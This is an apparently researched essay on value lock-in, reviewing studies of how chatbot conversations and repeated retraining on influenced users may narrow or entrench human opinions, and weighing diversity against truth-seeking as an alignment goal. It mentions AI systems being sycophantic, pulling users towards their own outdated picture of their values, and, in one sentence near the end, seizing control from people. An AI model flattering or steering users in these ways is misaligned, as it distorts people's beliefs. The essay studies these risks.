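Conversations with language models clearly change people's political opinions, but don't always bring those opinions closer together. *DeliberationBench* (2026) examined 4,088 such conversations and found that individual opinions changed by an average of 0.94 and 1.30 points on a 0–10 scale for two sets of questions. The changes resembled those in deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue in depth before giving their views. If that is the right comparison, much of the influence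 may be benign. However, deliberative polls also brought supporters of opposing parties closer together, while the conversations with models showed no sign of this convergence, which the lock-in hypothesis predicts.

Chatbots can also loosen entrenched opinions when they are designed to. *Just the Facts* (2026) investigates why dialogues with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but notes that part of the effect may come from how researchers measured belief. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a similar benefit from chatbots that defy people's expectations about partisans, but cautions that people with entrenched beliefs may not choose to talk to one.

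How an AI is designed can matter more than whether people use one. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had 711 Americans discuss divisive issues in small groups that they could leave and join freely. An AI suggested messages to some of them. How much people sorted themselves by opinion hardly changed when the suggestions drew only on the participant's own stance, but it decreased when they also drew on the other members' perspectives. Instructing people to write that way without the AI had no detectable effect on sorting.

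### Are ideas becoming less varied?

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from creative work. Doshi and Hauser found that AI help made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less diverse, as summarised in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). Field data complicate this. In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) followed 31,076 digital artists for 27 months and compared those who adopted AI image tools with similar artists who didn't. The adopters' total range of subjects grew faster after Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, was released in late 2022. Their average work was less likely to contain a new idea, but they produced so many more works that they still found more new ideas overall. An experiment that collects one story from each writer could not detect this effect.

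The novelty also became less concentrated. The top 10% of adopters accounted for nearly 35% of the most novel works before the AI tools arrived and about 23% by the end of 2023. Still, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the range of works extends, and that range can widen while most works become more alike.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, about 155 topics and sorted the 70 million resulting claims by meaning. In most model families, newer versions made more varied factual claims, though every system was still less varied than the top 40 Google results. One might expect the opposite trend if models were already absorbing narrowed human views, so this counts against a loop strong enough to dominate model development, but not against a weaker one that other improvements outweighed. It is also weak evidence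 about values, because a model can mention many facts about a controversy and always take the same side.

Claims that all models sound alike need similar care. Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that different models were converging on an "Artificial Hivemind". As an example, they said the models' metaphors for time formed just two clusters, rivers and weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead found one dominant metaphor, rivers, and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses collected for that paper and 90.2% of a set shared by Jiang and colleagues.

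They also checked the similarity score behind the wider claim. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above the threshold for being alike, because they answered the same prompt. Ordinary pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. Neither team asked a comparable group of people for their metaphors, and many people would also have said that time is a river, so it is unknown how much of the sameness is specific to models.

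## Should alignment research give priority to preserving diversity?

The argument for giving priority to diversity starts with a flaw in how developers train models. Preference learning treats human feedback as a "non-influenceable oracle", Qiu and colleagues' term for a source that the model can't affect. This assumption is false because models also influence the people they learn from. If a fall in variety is an early sign of lock-in, alignment researchers should favour methods that preserve a range of human views.

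Qiu and colleagues defend the premises of this argument but not its conclusion. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* they recommend randomised trials with people, more realistic simulations, and a search for lock-in in real settings such as science, where authors and reviewers may both rely on models that favour the same lines of research. They also want ways to monitor lock-in, and expect technical and policy remedies to become "much more tractable" after that. They sketch one technical remedy, which is to train models in a way that accounts for their effects on people. In *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, He and colleagues go slightly further, writing that "early interventions" may reverse dangerous outcomes. Neither paper claims that preserving diversity should take priority, so that claim needs separate support.

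The argument for giving diversity priority is weakest where it moves from using diversity as a warning sign to making it the target. A developer could raise measured diversity by having a chatbot mention more topics, while users continued to treat its answers as independent evidence. The measured loss of diversity is also modest so far. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found that AI use made ideas more alike by a small but statistically significant amount. The effect was stronger in tightly constrained tasks than in open-ended ones.

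### When agreement is good news

The main objection to prioritizing diversity is that people also come to agree when they learn the truth. In Qiu and colleagues' own mathematical model, disagreement disappears on both sides of the trust threshold, so researchers can't tell learning from lock-in by measuring diversity. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) likewise argues that uniform model output is not a problem in itself but becomes one when it threatens the diversity of what people know and think.

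Variety can also consist of mistakes. A standard identity, the diversity prediction theorem, makes the trade-off exact:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Variety improves a group's average guess when people's mistakes cancel out. Suppose the right answer is 10. If two people both guess 8, their average has a squared error of 4. If they guess 8 and 12, the average is right. If they guess 8 and 20, the guesses vary more, but the average is 14 and its squared error is 16. A developer who simply maximised variety would still choose 20 over 12.

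The best argument for preserving diversity is that it is valuable while a question is still open. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates researchers who can consult an AI tool that recommends the approach of whoever is currently doing best. It measures the community's success separately from its "transient" diversity, which is how long the researchers keep trying different approaches. In such a simulation, losing diversity is harmless once everyone has found the best approach. Moral questions have no agreed measure of success, so nobody can be sure when the search is over, which is a reason to keep alternatives available for longer.

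This reply is persuasive, but it supports something narrower than diversity of opinion. A society needs people who form their judgements independently, can find the arguments against the majority view, and can reopen a question if they discover a mistake, but it doesn't need a quota of people who defend slavery.

### Teaching models how values change

Qiu's earlier proposal, progress alignment, is that models should learn how human values change over time as well as what they are now. To study it, Qiu and colleagues built *ProgressGym* in 2024 from 38 GB of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained two language models to stand in for the people of the time. An AI agent then moves through the centuries and learns from the stand-ins' preferences. One benchmark scores how closely the agent follows changing values, and another scores how well it anticipates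 later ones. Only the third, PG-Coevolve, contains the feedback loop, because its stand-ins also learn from the agent.

The researchers compared two kinds of training. "Lifelong" methods repeat ordinary preference learning in every century, using the latest judgements. "Extrapolative" methods project the trend in past judgements forward and train the agent on the projection. On the test of anticipating later values, a lifelong method scored highest, at 31.7, even though it makes no predictions. The best extrapolative method scored 31.3. On PG-Coevolve, the best scores were 39.0 for extrapolation and 38.6 for lifelong training. When the researchers combined extrapolation with RLHF on that benchmark, the agent lost its ability to follow instructions and they could not score it.

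Qiu and colleagues called these results "merely exploratory" and reported that the stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The scores show that researchers can turn the problem into a benchmark, but they give little reason to think that anyone can forecast moral progress.

Progress alignment doesn't preserve diversity either. A model trained on a forecast of future morality would push all its users towards that forecast, and if the forecast were wrong, the feedback loop between users and model could entrench the error. Qiu and colleagues reasonably reply that a model that merely follows current values also tends to reinforce the status quo. Both methods influence people, so the choice between them depends on how much one trusts the forecast.

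### Training models to represent more people

Pluralistic alignment aims more directly at variety by building models that serve people with different values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites a study by Zhang and colleagues of 15,000 people in five countries. The study found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the responses of several language models. This matters for preference learning because the people comparing responses can't choose an answer that no model offers them.

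A pluralistic model would remove one cause of narrowing. In the walk-to-school example, it could present the case for letting a ten-year-old go alone as well as the majority's case against. But if its developer tuned it to match current opinion, it would present a 60–40 split as 60–40 and give people no new reason to change their minds. Representing more people makes the starting point fairer, but the model would still learn from users it had influenced, so their feedback would not be independent.

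Some developers instead train models on a constitution, a written set of principles. In a mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues, adding centrally chosen values wore away the differences between groups even when the groups had little influence on each other. The researchers suggest that constitutions whose principles vary with context might avoid this.

### From diversity to truth-seeking

Some of the researchers who wrote the lock-in paper have since put more emphasis on truth-seeking, which fits the objection about agreement better than a diversity target does. Zhonghao He's personal website lists two problems as the most important to work on: whether feedback loops will lead to lock-in, and whether developers can train truth-seeking AI. The Foresight Institute's profile *Tianyi Alex Qiu* describes a focus on human truth-seeking and moral progress.

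Their main result so far is a test of whether a model's reasoning merely confirms its first impression. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, start from the principle that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction in which its own belief will move. If I expect tomorrow's evidence to make me more confident, I should already be more confident today. They therefore fit a line across many questions:

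change in belief = M × initial belief + constant

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. If M is 0.1, claims the model initially rated 80% likely will gain 5 percentage points relative to claims it rated 30% likely, whatever the evidence. A separate language model rated how strongly each answer expressed a belief, and its ratings agreed well with those of two human evaluators on small samples.

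The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups in which models reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on posts from r/ChangeMyView, so entrenchment was worse on questions about values. Asking the models to think critically barely lowered the average slope, from 0.075 without the instruction to 0.072 with it. Having a model debate a copy of itself worked better on forecasting questions, where none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero, but it often produced larger slopes than ordinary reasoning when models judged academic papers.

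A model can have a positive slope without being biased. If its first answers were too cautious, moving towards the extremes would make it more accurate and also produce a positive slope. In forecasting, however, scores further from zero were associated with worse accuracy, which is evidence against this explanation. No such check exists for the value questions.

The score would be risky as a training target, because a model whose beliefs never changed would get a perfect score of zero. He et al. leave such training to future work and propose judging it by whether accuracy improves along with the score. They also haven't tested whether talking to a model with a better score makes people less entrenched in their views.

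### An assistant that remembers who you were

Tomašev and colleagues study a different route to lock-in, through personal assistants. Each user has values V, the assistant has a picture M of those values, and E stands for the values that best suit current social conditions. In the simplest version, with one user, they change as follows:

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The user learns from the environment at rate w, while the assistant pulls the user back towards its picture with strength α. That picture is always somewhat out of date because the assistant updates it at rate λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge it could equally be called influence.

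If social conditions drift at a steady speed v, the user ends up trailing them by a constant distance:

lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

At the paper's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If α rises to 0.5, the lag is six times what it would be without an assistant. Raising λ to 0.5 as well brings it back to double. In simulations of 1,000 users, recovery from a sudden change in conditions became much slower when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

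The harm can compound if institutions also follow public opinion. Suppose they do so as quickly as individuals learn. Without assistants, social conditions would then change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce, compared with a third with assistants at the default settings.

Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment as a remedy, which weakens the assistant's pull when the user is far from E and restores it once the user has caught up. In their simulation, a fixed assistant held the user to obsolete values, and adaptive alignment freed the user from them. It worked best when the assistant also updated its picture faster, because otherwise the old picture later pulled the user back.

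The conclusion that influence is harmful follows almost directly from the set-up, because the assistant knows nothing about E that the user doesn't. An assistant that supplied accurate information could shorten the lag. Adaptive alignment also requires a way to tell which values suit the times, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that a real system would need to approximate this. They also acknowledge that society may change for the worse, for example by eroding human rights, and that loyalty to older values would then be protective.

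"Lock-in" here means delay. After a single shock, the gap in the one-user equations always closes eventually. With α at 0.5 and the other parameters at their defaults, the user needs about 80 steps to close half the gap, compared with 14 without an assistant.

Lock-in and diversity loss are also separate in the model. When conditions are stable, the assistants' pull on people's values disappears in the long run, and groups lose their distinct values only because people influence each other. A million assistants could each keep one person close to a different set of past values, which would slow moral change while leaving plenty of variety. A policy of preserving diversity would not address that slowdown.

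### Would faster learning make the loop worse?

Learning faster from users helps in the DeepMind model, but in Qiu and colleagues' model, learning heavily from users is a cause of lock-in. These results are compatible because λ in the DeepMind model is a speed, while λ₁ in Qiu's is a weight. Raising λ replaces more of an old picture with a new one, whereas raising λ₁ makes the AI take more confidence from its users. With 100 users and λ₂ at 0.09, raising λ₁ from 0.09 to 0.12 increases the product (N−1)λ₁λ₂ from 0.81 to 1.08, which crosses the lock-in threshold.

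Retraining more often at the same weight would leave that product unchanged, but above the threshold it could still do harm, because beliefs would settle before people had gathered much evidence. In the earlier example, 24 rounds largely fixed the population's belief. Those rounds would cover 24 years of evidence if developers retrained annually, but only two years if they retrained monthly. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, an AI that updates too quickly also impairs learning.

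An assistant can avoid this conflict by keeping what it learns about a user separate from what it presents as evidence. If a parent decides the walk to school is safer than they had thought, the assistant should remember that the next day and help plan a route. It shouldn't use that parent's opinion as evidence when it tells other parents how safe the walk is.

### How neglected is the problem?

In the 2024 funding application, Qiu estimated that fewer than three full-time researchers in the AI safety community, Qiu included, were working on value lock-in. A later proposal by Qiu and Chugh, *Operationalizing value lock-in from frontier AI systems*, put the number below five. The 2024 application raised $0, which is consistent with neglect but also with funders having considered the idea and found it unconvincing. Funding came later. The lock-in paper credits the Cooperative AI Foundation,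 the Foresight Institute and a Sony research award, among others, and the Martingale Score paper also credits Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

The 2024 estimates are now out of date. Tomašev and colleagues have brought the subject into a leading AI company. Formation Research works on lock-in more broadly, and said in its own funding pitch that almost no empirical work had been done since Bostrom discussed the idea in 2014. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) treat feedback loops as one of three main ways AI could damage people's ability to form accurate beliefs. The other two are persuasion and manipulation, and cognitive offloading (leaving one's thinking to a machine). The review has 30 authors, including He and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and they state that feedback loops are already making ideas more uniform.

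How neglected the problem looks depends on which related research one counts. Research on sycophancy should count for a good deal, since it addresses the same double counting of users' opinions. Pluralistic alignment should count in part, because it can stop a model from amplifying the majority but usually doesn't change the retraining loop. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people will lose influence over society as they hand more of its work to AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) discusses it alongside the homogenisation of knowledge, but most work on it shouldn't count, because people could lose influence while their views stay diverse.

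On this assessment, AI's effects on belief are no longer a neglected subject, but researchers still appear to neglect what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on data from people it has already influenced. A newcomer would add more by studying this than by producing another measure of how similar chatbots' answers are.

### Can researchers make progress?

Qiu's application mentions a doubter, identified only as "Dan", who in mid-2022 considered the problem important and neglected but not tractable. The application doesn't quote Dan's reasons, but Qiu guesses that Dan was thinking of how hard it would be to work out moral progress completely. Qiu replies that this isn't necessary, because imperfect remedies could still be better than the alternative, which Qiu takes to be lock-in.

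The reply is right in principle, since doctors can treat an infection without a complete theory of health. But doctors can tell whether the patient is recovering, and nobody yet has an accepted measure of lock-in. Lineage diversity measures which topics people raise, and the Martingale Score measures how models reason. Neither measures whether people remain able to change their minds for good reasons, and without such a measure researchers can't show that an imperfect remedy beats doing nothing. Some remedies could also make things worse, as a confident but mistaken moral forecast would. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues on philosophical grounds that any fixed set of values will fail an AI system once it stops updating, but leaves open whether the alternatives can work.

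Measurement is the most tractable part of this research. Qiu and Chugh proposed starting with it, through a pilot study with a planned sample of 1,620 and a budget of about $9,500. A good study would follow people for months, give them strong new evidence, and compare how far users of different chatbots revise their views.

Testing the whole loop is harder without an AI company's help, because outsiders can't train two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether they learned from recent users. Both of Qiu's proposals list being ignored by AI companies as a way the work could fail. Companies may also hesitate to adopt a remedy that makes a chatbot less agreeable, if users prefer agreement. Tomašev and colleagues' paper, though it contains only mathematics and simulations, suggests that at least one company is interested.

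Even if this work is tractable, more urgent risks may deserve priority. If AI systems able to seize control from people arrive within a few years, developers will have completed few rounds of retraining before then, and diverse public opinion would offer little protection against those systems. Qiu argues that value lock-in is also urgent because it is one of the few existential risks that could occur before AI transforms society. This argument depends on the chatbot loop causing permanent lock-in, which is the least supported part of the case for the problem's importance.

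Yang and colleagues give a better reason not to wait, arguing that people's ability to handle every other risk may depend on how well their institutions can still reason and correct mistakes. This favours work on truth-seeking and misplaced trust more than work on diversity. It also justifies some spending now, since a pilot costing less than $10,000 would take almost nothing away from research on AI takeover. Moving whole preference-learning teams onto diversity would divert a great deal of effort and be hard to justify until a trial shows that the loop changes what people believe.
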